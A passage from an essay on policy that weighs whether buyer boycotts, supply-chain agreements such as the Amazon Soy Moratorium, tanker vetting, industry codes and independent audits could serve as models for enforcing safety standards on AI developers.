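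Share prices also don't measure everything the South Africa campaign achieved. Campaigners had spent years building support for the trade and investment sanctions that the US Congress imposed in 1986 over President Reagan's veto. Apartheid ended for many reasons, including resistance inside the country, foreign banks' refusal to renew loans and the end of the Cold War.

### Why the famous cases mislead

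People remember successful boycotts, such as the Montgomery bus boycott, better than the many that nobody joined. Suppose campaigners call 40 boycotts and win 10. If historians write about half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, readers will learn of five successes and three failures and conclude that boycotts work 63% of the time, when the true rate is 25%.

Counts that start from a list of boycotts come closer to the lower figure. Monroe Friedman collected 90 American boycotts from the 1970s and judged about a quarter of them at least partly successful. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), by the sociologist Brayden King, covers boycotts that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, and roughly a quarter of them won some concession. Both counts probably omit most boycotts that attracted no attention. A concession can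 also be small, and the company may have been planning the change anyway.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Egorov and Harstad note in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (LSE, 2018) that many companies give in to minor demands before a boycott begins. Suppose the campaigners in the example above had approached 100 companies, of which 60 conceded quietly and 40 were boycotted. With 10 successful boycotts, they would have won 70 times out of 100, but a list of boycotts would include only the 40 hardest cases.

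The sales studies have the same problem, because researchers choose boycotts that made national news and involved products whose sales are well recorded, such as groceries. Most of these boycotts protested a political statement or a foreign government, so the studies are better evidence of how long shoppers stay angry than of whether a manufacturer would adopt a safety standard.

### Concessions without much lost revenue

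Spotify kept its subscribers during the 2022 boycott, but within days it published its content rules and promised to add notices to podcasts about COVID-19. It kept the podcast that Neil Young had objected to. Its share price fell by 12% around the time of the controversy. Journalists blamed the boycott, but Liaukonytė and colleagues found no loss of customers that would justify the fall.

King's results fit this pattern. Boycotts were most likely to win concessions when they got a lot of press coverage and the target's sales or reputation had already declined. Such a company may reasonably fear what employees, investors and legislators will do next, even if customers are still buying. It is also more likely to give in when meeting the demand costs little, as it did for the tuna canners.

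Customers sometimes leave in large numbers, but only briefly. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace organised protests across Europe, and sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40% at one point. Shell abandoned the plan, although the British government had approved it. Disposal on land cost more, but Shell paid for it only once. A developer that agreed to careful testing would pay for it with every new model, and its competitors could take advantage each time.

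Greenpeace later apologised for greatly overestimating how much oil was left on board. Broccardo and colleagues warn that a campaign's power to change people's values doesn't guarantee that its goal is good. An AI boycott could likewise impose a standard that attracts attention but does little for safety.

Egorov and Harstad argue that boycotts work best in highly competitive industries, where customers can easily find a substitute and a company with thin margins can't afford to lose them. Shell fits this description, while Nestlé, with its dominant position, held out until regulators acted. But rivals in such an industry are also more likely to undercut a company that gives in, so the argument applies better to a one-off demand like Brent Spar than to a permanent safety standard.

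Public pressure also works best on well-known companies. King studied boycotts that had been covered in newspapers, and their targets were mostly large firms with a reputation to protect. A company that hasn't adopted the standards is harder to embarrass if it supplies other businesses. For example, many people who use Cursor's Composer 2.5 have probably never heard of Moonshot, which developed its underlying model.

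## Agreements among large buyers: Amazon soy, cattle and oil tankers

Few people who eat chicken nuggets know which company traded the soy that fed the chickens, so shoppers can put little pressure on soy traders. In 2006 campaigners put pressure on the traders' customers instead. That May, Greenpeace published a report linking three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of millions of hectares of Amazon forest. McDonald's and Walmart then decided to stop using soy from newly cleared land, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Study shows Brazil's Soy Moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon* (2015). By July, two Brazilian trade associations had announced a two-year ban on buying such soy. Their members handled about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon.

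### How the soy moratorium worked

The Amazon Soy Moratorium lasted almost twenty years. Its members renewed it every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely. They agreed not to buy or finance soy from land cleared after a cutoff date. The cutoff was originally July 2006, but the members later moved it to July 2008 to match Brazil's Forest Code, the law that sets how much forest landowners must keep. The change allowed soy from land cleared in those two years. The cutoff then stayed fixed.

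A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies monitored compliance with the rule. Each year it mapped soy fields in municipalities that grew a sizeable amount, compared them with the government's satellite record of forest clearing, and used a public land registry to find the owners. It gave all members the same list of farms that had broken the rule, so no trader had to build its own tracking system.

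Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, count this shared monitoring among the main reasons for the agreement's success. Another was that a farm couldn't sell soy from old fields to members while selling soy from new fields to other buyers. The research received funding from WWF-Switzerland, and its authors include staff of WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which both belonged to the working group and took part in the court case over the moratorium.

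The rule against splitting covered a farm's whole soy crop but not land used for anything else, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle and go on selling soy from an older field. Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, found at least 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso that had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, while traders had excluded only 115 farms.

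### What happened to the forest

Gibbs and colleagues compared maps of new soy fields with maps of forest clearing. In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30% of new soy land in the Amazon came directly from forest. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 1%. In the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna where the moratorium didn't apply, between 11% and 23% of each year's new soy land still replaced native vegetation.

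These figures don't show how much forest the agreement saved, because the government was also stepping up enforcement and creating reserves, and a landowner who stops clearing for soy may clear for cattle instead. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, therefore counted clearing for any purpose. They compared land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, in both the Amazon and the Cerrado, before and after 2006.

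Yearly clearing in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land where soy can grow than on other land. A general crackdown in the Amazon should have reduced clearing equally on both, so it doesn't explain this gap. Lower soy prices should have produced the same gap in the Cerrado, but the gap there was 0.42 points. Subtracting this from the Amazon figure leaves 0.56 points for the moratorium. The full model, which estimates all the comparisons together, gives 0.66, with a margin of error of 0.32.

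By this estimate, the moratorium reduced clearing on soy-suitable Amazon land by 35% over its first ten years, saving 18,000 (plus or minus 9,000) square kilometres of forest. That accounts for about a quarter of the fall in clearing on such land since 2002.

The estimate is much larger than the soy fields alone can explain. Soy gained about 1.3 million hectares in the Amazon from the start of the moratorium to 2014. If 30% of that had come from forest, the loss would have been 3,900 square kilometres, roughly a fifth of Heilmayr and colleagues' estimate. They suggest that the moratorium also discouraged ranchers and speculators, who could no longer expect to sell newly cleared land to soy farmers. This deterrent effect is plausible, but it is also the part of the estimate most likely to include the effect of something else that changed on Amazon soy land in those years.

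The strongest evidence for the agreement itself comes from Mato Grosso, where Heilmayr and colleagues could see which places the working group monitored and which properties were in the land registry:

| Land in Mato Grosso | Change in yearly clearing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Neither monitored nor registered | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| Monitored only | −1.14 |
| Registered only | −1.15 |
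| Monitored and registered | −1.53 |

Registration had no clear effect in places or years that the moratorium didn't cover. Landowners apparently responded when buyers threatened to refuse their soy and could find out who had broken the rule, as Stigler's argument about cartels would predict. The traders got much of this information from satellites and a registry that taxpayers had already paid for. AI buyers have no comparable public record of how developers test and secure their models.

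Buyers outside the agreement could have weakened it much more than they did. They bought about 10% of Amazon soy, several times the 1.4% of the crop that was planted in breach of the rule. Gibbs and colleagues point out that a few traders had considerable control over both purchases and credit. A farmer who cleared forest for soy would have needed an outside buyer within trucking distance every year, and probably another source of loans. An AI customer, by contrast, can switch to a non-adopter on the other side of the world in an afternoon.

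### Why compliance was cheap

Farmers could obey the moratorium and still expand, because the Amazon had between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of suitable land cleared before the cutoff. The soy area more than tripled under the agreement. Even in 2024, according to Rausch and colleagues, soy farmers had enough eligible land on their own farms to expand by nearly 20% without clearing forest.

Critics quoted in Mongabay's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2017) attribute the agreement's apparent success mostly to the availability of land that had already been cleared. They have a point, but farmers in the Cerrado still ploughed up native vegetation even though the region had 42.5 million hectares of cleared land suitable for soy. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because much of that land was far from the areas where soy farming was expanding fastest.

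Rausch and colleagues also found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received for soy in markets under the moratorium and in nearby markets outside it. In the simple market described earlier, a coalition that pays no premium is probably just switching suppliers. Soy is an exception because the members bought nearly all of it and most farmers could comply at almost no cost by expanding onto old pasture instead of forest.

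A coalition of AI buyers can't count on such favourable conditions. Soy farmers could expand onto spare pasture, but an AI developer slowed down by testing and security has no equivalent option.

### Measured leakage

Clearing could still move elsewhere in two ways. Soy farmers could expand in the Cerrado, where moratorium members could still buy soy from newly cleared land. Soy could also replace pasture in the Amazon and push cattle into the forest. In *Reviver a moratória da soja*, Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026) want Brazil to revive the moratorium but say that ranchers often sold or leased land to soy farmers and used the money to buy and clear cheap land in remote areas.

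If the moratorium had pushed clearing into the nearby Cerrado, the 35% estimate would also be too high, because Heilmayr and colleagues used the Cerrado for comparison. They found little evidence of such a shift, according to the UCSB Bren School, where Heilmayr works.

*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) uses an economic model that also tracks how price changes affect places far from the Amazon. It estimates that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offsets 43–50% of the forest saved by soy buyers' policies. Clearing in other countries offsets less than 3%, because the soy production that moved abroad went mostly to existing farmland in the United States.

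If half of the 18,000 square kilometres leaked in this way, the moratorium still saved about 9,000, nearly six times the area of Greater London. But the model's estimate depends on assumptions about how strongly farmers respond to prices, just as the leakage formula depends on its elasticities.

### The farmers' case

The Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80% of their land as forest and lets them clear the rest, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP News. A farmer who legally cleared part of that 20% after July 2008 could grow soy there but had almost no buyers for it. He had no vote on the buying rule, which traders and environmental groups wrote, and got no higher price in return. A farmer who had cleared land illegally before the cutoff could still sell to members.

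Rausch and colleagues reply that few soy farmers were in this position. Ending the moratorium would make only about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared, soy-suitable land eligible, mostly on properties that don't currently grow soy. Soy farms have about 60,000 hectares of forest left that they could legally clear. These small totals don't reduce the loss to a landowner whose property is included in them, and other private properties in the Amazon contain about 9.1 million hectares of soy-suitable forest that their owners could legally clear. Rausch and colleagues suspect that the profits from opening new land explain much of the opposition, but those owners were also giving up a legal use of their land.

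Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, also disputes the moratorium's benefits. It relies on a study from IBCI, a Brazilian competition institute, that found no measurable effect on total Amazon deforestation and attributed the decline to government policy. *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (Barros, 2026) describes the study and the objections to it. IBCI left out the municipalities that the government had singled out for heavy deforestation, to avoid crediting the moratorium with the results of a government crackdown. But this also removed the places with the most clearing to prevent.

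Total deforestation is a fair measure of the moratorium because forest cleared for displaced cattle is lost too. This weakens the defenders' complaint that it is the wrong measure since soy directly causes only a small part of it. A better reply is that Heilmayr and colleagues also counted all clearing on soy-suitable land, tested whether the government's blacklist of municipalities could explain their result, and still found an effect.

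The IBCI study also reports that farmers under the moratorium received lower prices. This finding comes from a survey of 1,091 farmers in Mato Grosso who volunteered and mostly reported their own prices, so farmers with a grievance may be overrepresented. The study states that nobody paid its authors for the work, although one of them had prepared an opinion for Brazil's national farm confederation. Both sides include interested parties, so the satellite comparisons, whose data other researchers can check, deserve more weight than either side's claims about prices.

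### How the agreement collapsed

Mato Grosso, where farmers grew about 85% of the Amazon's soy in the mid-2010s, passed a law in 2024 denying tax breaks and public land to companies whose buying rules go beyond legal requirements. *Inicial ADI 7774* (2025), a petition against the law, quotes the law's sponsor as wanting to make room for companies that recognise the sovereignty of Brazil's laws. Justice Flávio Dino of the Supreme Court first suspended the law, then allowed its tax clause to take effect on 1 January 2026. In the court's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025), he reasoned that a state need not grant new tax breaks to companies that demand more than the law does.

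The agriculture committee of Brazil's lower house had complained to CADE, the national competition authority. On 18 August 2025 CADE's investigators opened a case against two trade associations and some 30 companies, and ordered the working group to stop its audits and stop sharing lists of farms. CADE described the moratorium as an anticompetitive agreement among competitors, and said companies could face fines of up to 20% of their yearly turnover.

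A federal court suspended that order within days, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026) by the law firm Lefosse. *Soy moratorium suspension in Brazil provisionally overturned by CADE* (Santiago, 2025) reports that CADE's tribunal voted 4–2 on 30 September to put the order on hold until the end of the year. In November Dino froze every case about the moratorium, including CADE's, until the Supreme Court could rule.

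So in January the competition case was frozen but the tax clause was in force, and the main traders left the moratorium that month. They had R$4.7 billion at stake, according to *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (Costa, 2026). Their association, Abiove, said any company could stay in and give up Mato Grosso's tax breaks. By July the moratorium's website no longer listed any signatories, according to *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (Mongabay, 2026).

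On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the state laws but ruled that the moratorium was lawful. The majority followed Dino's opinion that nothing prevented private companies from agreeing on stricter buying rules, according to Agência Brasil's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (2026). Only the court's president, Edson Fachin, would have struck down the laws, because he thought a state shouldn't use taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires. Three other justices wanted to leave the competition question to CADE. One of them, Dias Toffoli, called the agreement a cartel that hurt small and medium farmers, according to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*.

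CADE dismissed its case in September without deciding whether the moratorium broke competition law. On 7 October it rejected a last appeal by Mato Grosso's soy growers and closed the case for good. It also fined them R$250,000 for delaying the proceedings, but a federal court suspended collection a week later.

### Cheaper rivals or political retaliation

Rausch and colleagues find that members increased their presence in the Amazon over the years. That presence would have shrunk if cheaper rivals had slowly worn the agreement down. The agreement held for nearly two decades and collapsed in the month when members began to lose their tax breaks for staying in it.

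The tax law worked by giving traders that left the moratorium an advantage over those that stayed, which the market had not done. Suppose a trader earns $20 on every $1,000 of soy, and $8 of that comes from a state tax break. A trader that stays in the moratorium loses the tax break and earns $12. A rival that leaves keeps the full $20, so it can pay farmers up to $8 more for the same soy and still earn $12. Each trader may be willing to stay if all the others do, but none wants to keep paying full tax after its rivals leave.

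The threat of fines from CADE probably mattered too, since a company could reasonably have left to reduce its legal risk. But the traders showed no sign of returning after the Supreme Court removed that threat in August. Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense. Some traders may also have been glad of an excuse to leave, since the biggest customer for Brazilian soy is China and the campaign that started the moratorium had relied on Western brands.

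A coalition of AI buyers would be open to the same kind of attack if its members depended on government contracts or on tax breaks for data centres. A legislature that disliked the safety standard could push companies to leave by making membership expensive, without banning the standard.

Foreign governments can also retaliate against laws that penalize these agreements. In June 2026 the US trade representative cited the Mato Grosso law in a decision that provides the legal basis for a 25% tariff on Brazil, arguing that pressure on voluntary forest pledges gives Brazilian producers an unfair advantage. This makes the law more costly for Brazil but doesn't restore any trader's tax break.

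### After the exit

Most of the companies that left still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation. In Superinteressante's *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, Tiago Reis of WWF-Brazil, who co-wrote the *Science* analysis by Rausch and colleagues, predicts that traders will send checked soy to the European Union and sell the rest without checks at home and in Asia. This would be a clear case of re-sorting. The EU takes about 15% of Brazil's soy, and far more than that already comes from land cleared long ago, so traders could supply every European buyer without changing what any farmer does.

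Rausch and colleagues predict that the end of the agreement will cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of about 0.67 million. The 1.4 million hectares equal about 17% of the area deforested in the Brazilian Amazon over the past decade. They projected the earlier estimate of the moratorium's effect forward, so the uncertainty in that estimate also applies to their prediction. The prediction doesn't account for recent changes such as the growth of biofuels in the region.

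Aprosoja told the Supreme Court that deforestation had fallen by 38% in the first half of 2026, contrary to the alarming forecasts. Abiove attributed the fall to the lasting effects of the moratorium and public policies. Six months of data can't settle the argument, because federal enforcement also affects deforestation, and landowners may wait to see whether the traders' exit is permanent before they invest in clearing land.

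### Cattle that change ranches

In 2009, after another Greenpeace campaign and pressure from federal prosecutors, Brazil's largest meatpackers similarly agreed to stop buying cattle from ranches with new deforestation. Cattle are harder to trace than soy, which satellites can monitor in the field, because they often live on several ranches before slaughter. The meatpackers mainly checked the last ranch, so a rancher could raise calves on newly cleared land and sell them to a ranch without new deforestation, which then sold them to the meatpacker.

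In 2017, Jennifer Alix-Garcia and Holly Gibbs found that properties that had joined the land registry early cleared less forest after nearby slaughterhouses signed, but that increased clearing on other properties cancelled the gain. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* similarly reports that ranches selling directly to the meatpackers reduced their clearing, but other ranches often passed cattle through them, and overall deforestation hardly changed.

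Some slaughterhouses also never signed, so a rancher could sell to one of them. Levy, Cammelli and colleagues (2023), in *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon could be halved*, are more positive about the promises' effect. They estimate that the largest meatpackers' commitments reduced clearing for cattle by about 15% between 2010 and 2018, and that the reduction could have been around half if every company had made and enforced the same promise. The second figure is a projection, and enforcing the promise would require tracking animals from birth.

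Soy had the same gap, though a smaller one. Some traders bought part of their supply through intermediaries, and only 45% wrote the moratorium's rules into their contracts for such purchases. In 2018 farmers grew soy on 882 square kilometres of land cleared after the cutoff, equal to 4.8% of the deforestation in the monitored area.

A coalition of AI buyers that checks only its direct suppliers would miss indirect ones, as the meatpackers did. For example, it would miss a model like Kimi inside Cursor's software.

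Even a promise that companies keep may change very little. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance but no additionality*, a July 2026 study, found that companies largely complied but that forests fared about as well as they would have without the commitments. The companies had typically applied the rule to all their operations, so selective compliance wasn't the problem. A company-level standard also has no effect if it only requires what firms were going to do anyway.

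### Tankers and the shadow fleet

Oil companies need safe tankers partly because a spill can cost them a fortune and ruin their reputation, but much of the harm falls on people along the coast. In 1993 the Oil Companies International Marine Forum, an industry body founded after the *Torrey Canyon* spill of 1967, started the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE). Before that, several oil companies might inspect the same ship separately.

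Under SIRE, an accredited inspector goes aboard and works through a standard set of questions about the ship and its crew. The report goes into a shared database, where other companies can buy it and the ship's operator can add comments. Each company decides for itself which ships to hire, partly to avoid trouble with competition law, and SIRE gives no pass or fail grade. The soy traders, by contrast, all worked from one list of farms to refuse. AI buyers could copy the tanker model by sharing test reports on developers without agreeing on whom to reject.

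Inspections can miss serious faults, and companies may interpret the results too generously. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a tanker almost 25 years old, broke in two off Brittany while carrying fuel oil for the French company Total. Total had vetted the ship, and French courts later convicted the company of vetting it negligently. The ruling gave oil companies a stronger reason to vet ships carefully than their promises to one another could.

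It is uncertain how much SIRE has contributed to the decline in tanker spills. Spills of more than seven tonnes fell from about 79 a year in the 1970s to about six a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution federation. But they had already fallen to about 45 a year in the 1980s, before SIRE existed. Governments also required double hulls, inspected more ships in port and made polluters pay more, while navigation improved. Because SIRE covers ships all over the world, researchers have no equivalent of the Cerrado to compare with.

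Oil companies tend to become more selective once a tanker is about 15 years old. Its owner can scrap it, spend money to keep it acceptable, or find a less demanding customer. Sanctions on Iran, Venezuela and, since 2022, Russia have created many such customers, who need ships for oil that mainstream companies won't carry. The discount on that oil can make up for the extra trouble. The result is the *shadow fleet*, a large group of mostly ageing tankers with obscure owners and often doubtful insurance.

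Estimates of the fleet's size range from several hundred ships to well over a thousand, depending on the definition. By December 2025 the European Union alone had put almost 600 on its sanctions list. The fleet shows how quickly outside buyers can support a separate market once they have a strong enough reason. It exists mainly because of sanctions, though, so it isn't evidence that strict vetting drives business to unsafe ships. Because of the fleet, an old tanker that the oil companies stop hiring may now work for several more years instead of being scrapped.

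It is hard to establish how much more often these ships have accidents, because some turn off their tracking signals or change names and flags, so researchers can't easily count their voyages. In May 2023 the *Pablo*, a 26-year-old tanker with suspected links to the Iranian oil trade, exploded off Malaysia. Three of its crew went missing, no insurer came forward, and the wreck stayed there for months. The ship had already unloaded its cargo, but with full tanks it could have polluted the coasts of countries that had never hired it.

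## Private codes, audits and certificates

A buyer can check a supplier itself, with its own money at stake, and still misjudge it. Total had vetted the tanker *Erika* before it broke in two. Most buyers have neither the staff nor the access to check suppliers, so they rely on certificates, which help them only if unsafe producers find it hard to get one.

### What a certificate does, and how it fails

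Suppose buyers would pay $10 extra for a safe product but can't tell which products are safe, and making a product safe costs the producer $8. If half of all products are safe, buyers will pay about $5 extra for any of them. That doesn't cover the $8, so producers stop making safe products, and buyers then pay nothing extra. With a reliable certificate, buyers can pay the full $10 extra for certified products, and a safe producer keeps $2 of it after covering the cost of safety.

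The certificate doesn't have to be perfect. Let P be the extra profit that a certified producer earns before paying for safety, c the cost of being safe, and q the chance that an unsafe producer gets the certificate anyway. If safe producers always pass, safety is the better choice when

P · (1 − q) > c

If P is $10 and c is $8, the certificate works as long as fewer than one in five unsafe producers pass. If half of them pass, P must exceed $16. For a buyer coalition, P is the profit a producer loses when the coalition stops buying from it, so a careless certifier weakens even a large coalition.

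When a certificate is easy to get, producers with poor records have the most to gain from it, because it makes them look like everyone else. Good producers may give it up if it gets a bad reputation.

Producers can also choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers accept a certificate only if certified producers average at least 60. A certifier with a pass mark of 20 just meets that condition, since scores from 20 to 100 average 60. Producers will choose it over a certifier with a pass mark of 50, and four fifths of them will pass. If buyers instead believe that scores are spread evenly from 40 to 100, they expect an average of 70 across all producers, so a certifier can pass everyone.

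*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how the sponsor of a product or standard chooses among certifiers. When the range of certifiers is limited, the sponsor has to make more concessions to users than it would like. A coalition could use this by accepting only a few named certifiers.

The buyers in the example aren't fooled, since they get the average they asked for, but they ask only for what matters to them. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *Certifying New Technologies*, show that in a simple setting a certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. Serving users isn't enough when the harm falls on other people. For example, a certifier could satisfy every customer of an AI developer without checking whether a thief could steal the model.

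Finally, an auditor may tell its client what the client wants to hear. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a well-known private labour standard. An auditor can miss such hazards through haste or incompetence as well as bias, so we can't tell from a disaster like this how much it matters who pays the auditor. A field experiment in India tested that directly between 2009 and 2011.

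### A chemical industry code without penalties

Trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, according to Nash, who lists such codes for the United States. The chemical industry became one of these industries after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code called Responsible Care and required all members to follow it.

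The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it set its own target and could count a plan to use less office paper. It assessed its own progress each year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s it hadn't expelled any member for breaking the code.

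In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution anyway. They used emissions data that factories had to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the facilities.

Adding up pounds of chemicals would have been misleading, because the list ran from food colouring to chlorine gas. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others like it:

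relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the facility's size and line of business

Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. Large, well-known firms and firms that mainly made chemicals were also more likely to be members. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Both findings fit the theory that a code attracts leaders who want to protect a shared reputation and poor performers who want protection from criticism.

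Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at members' falling emissions might have credited the code.

The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is weaker. When King and Lenox compared changes within each firm, to remove lasting differences between firms, members' slower relative improvement could have been chance. Few firms joined or left after 1990, which limited this test's ability to detect an effect. King and Lenox also suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to firms that hadn't joined, in which case it did some good outside its membership.

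A 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members. Another study they published that year found that the code reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and kills its own staff, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A code without penalties may well help firms do what is already in their interest. If that explains the difference, a voluntary AI code should be better at preventing failures that cost developers money than at protecting people outside the company.

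Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the association's reply that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members had to follow a security programme with outside verification. The 1990s results therefore don't describe the new system.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident. According to Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear companies also faced less competition than chemical companies, so a careful company had less reason to fear that a rival would undercut it.

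### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and nobody routinely repeated the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

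Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a two-year trial and left the rest under the old rules. In the trial group, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid all auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

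Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, but few of the engineers' readings did. This pattern would be expected if auditors were inventing readings low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

Across all the pollutants, Duflo and colleagues' estimates imply the following:

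| | Old system | Trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Violations missing from the auditors' reports | about 65% | about 14% |

The last row is an estimate of q in the earlier formula. When 65% of violators pass, the penalty for failing has to be nearly three times the cost of compliance to make complying worthwhile for a plant. When 14% pass, a penalty 1.2 times the cost is enough. A coalition that can't increase its market share can therefore get much the same effect by improving its audits.

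Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more pollution at the trial plants, so the difference didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every trial plant got the whole package. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect.

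Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, emissions at the trial plants averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the smaller change in air pollution could be due to chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the reductions came mainly from plants far above it. The average difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect dropped to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

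The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Better audits gave information to a regulator that was already willing to punish polluters. A buyer coalition could copy the audit system fairly easily, by paying auditors from members' fees and assigning them at random, but it would still have to be willing to stop buying from producers that fail.

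### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed with five clothing factories inside. The collapse killed 1,135 people and injured 2,500, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*. Auditors working for Western brands had visited some of the factories, but they had checked working conditions and not whether the building was structurally sound.

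Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The signatories, most of them European, eventually numbered about 220. The brands paid for inspections through fees based on how much they bought, so factories neither chose nor paid the engineers who inspected them. The Accord published each inspection report with a list of repairs and deadlines.

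If a factory refused to make repairs, it first received warnings. After that, all signatories had to stop buying from it, including those that had never complained. Suppose a factory earns $50,000 a year from each of eight signatories, and its repairs would cost $300,000. The owner may prefer to look for a replacement if one buyer leaves, but if all eight leave, the factory loses $400,000 in the first year, more than the repairs would have cost.

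The Accord also bound the buyers. Unions could take a brand to arbitration for neglecting its duties, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the decision. In 2016 the two union federations brought cases against two brands for failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time or to help them afford the work. Both brands settled, and one paid $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. Members of the cartels Stigler described can cheat because nobody catches them, but the unions had the inspection reports and could punish a brand that ignored them.

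A group of North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, objected to the Accord's legal risks and formed the 29-member Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead, in effect shopping for an agreement as producers shop for certifiers. According to *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020), the Alliance, like the Accord, inspected factories and stopped buying from those that didn't make repairs, but it made fewer binding commitments, including on who would pay.

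By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards that inspectors originally found by the time the first Accord ended in May 2018, though most still had some original repairs to finish that year. The Alliance reported 93% when it closed at the end of 2018. These averages can mislead because they count a missing exit sign and a missing fire alarm system as one hazard each. They can also rise when a bad factory is dropped. If nine factories have fixed 95% of their hazards and a tenth has fixed 35%, the average is 89%. Suspending the tenth raises the average to 95%, even though no more hazards have been fixed.

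Both groups did drop factories. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 156 factory closures over violations of the Accord's standards and 97 factories from which Alliance buyers stopped purchasing. It estimates that the two agreements covered about 40% of the country's clothing factories and 75% of the workers. No disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza has happened since, but such disasters are so rare that a few years without one are only weak evidence that the agreements made factories safer.

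Many of the remaining factories were small subcontractors. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of Bangladesh's clothing factories in 2015 were unregistered and supplied exporters only indirectly. An inspected factory could pass some of its work to an unregistered one. But buyers also seem to have become more reluctant to use factories that subcontracted, so the number of workers in unsafe buildings could have risen or fallen.

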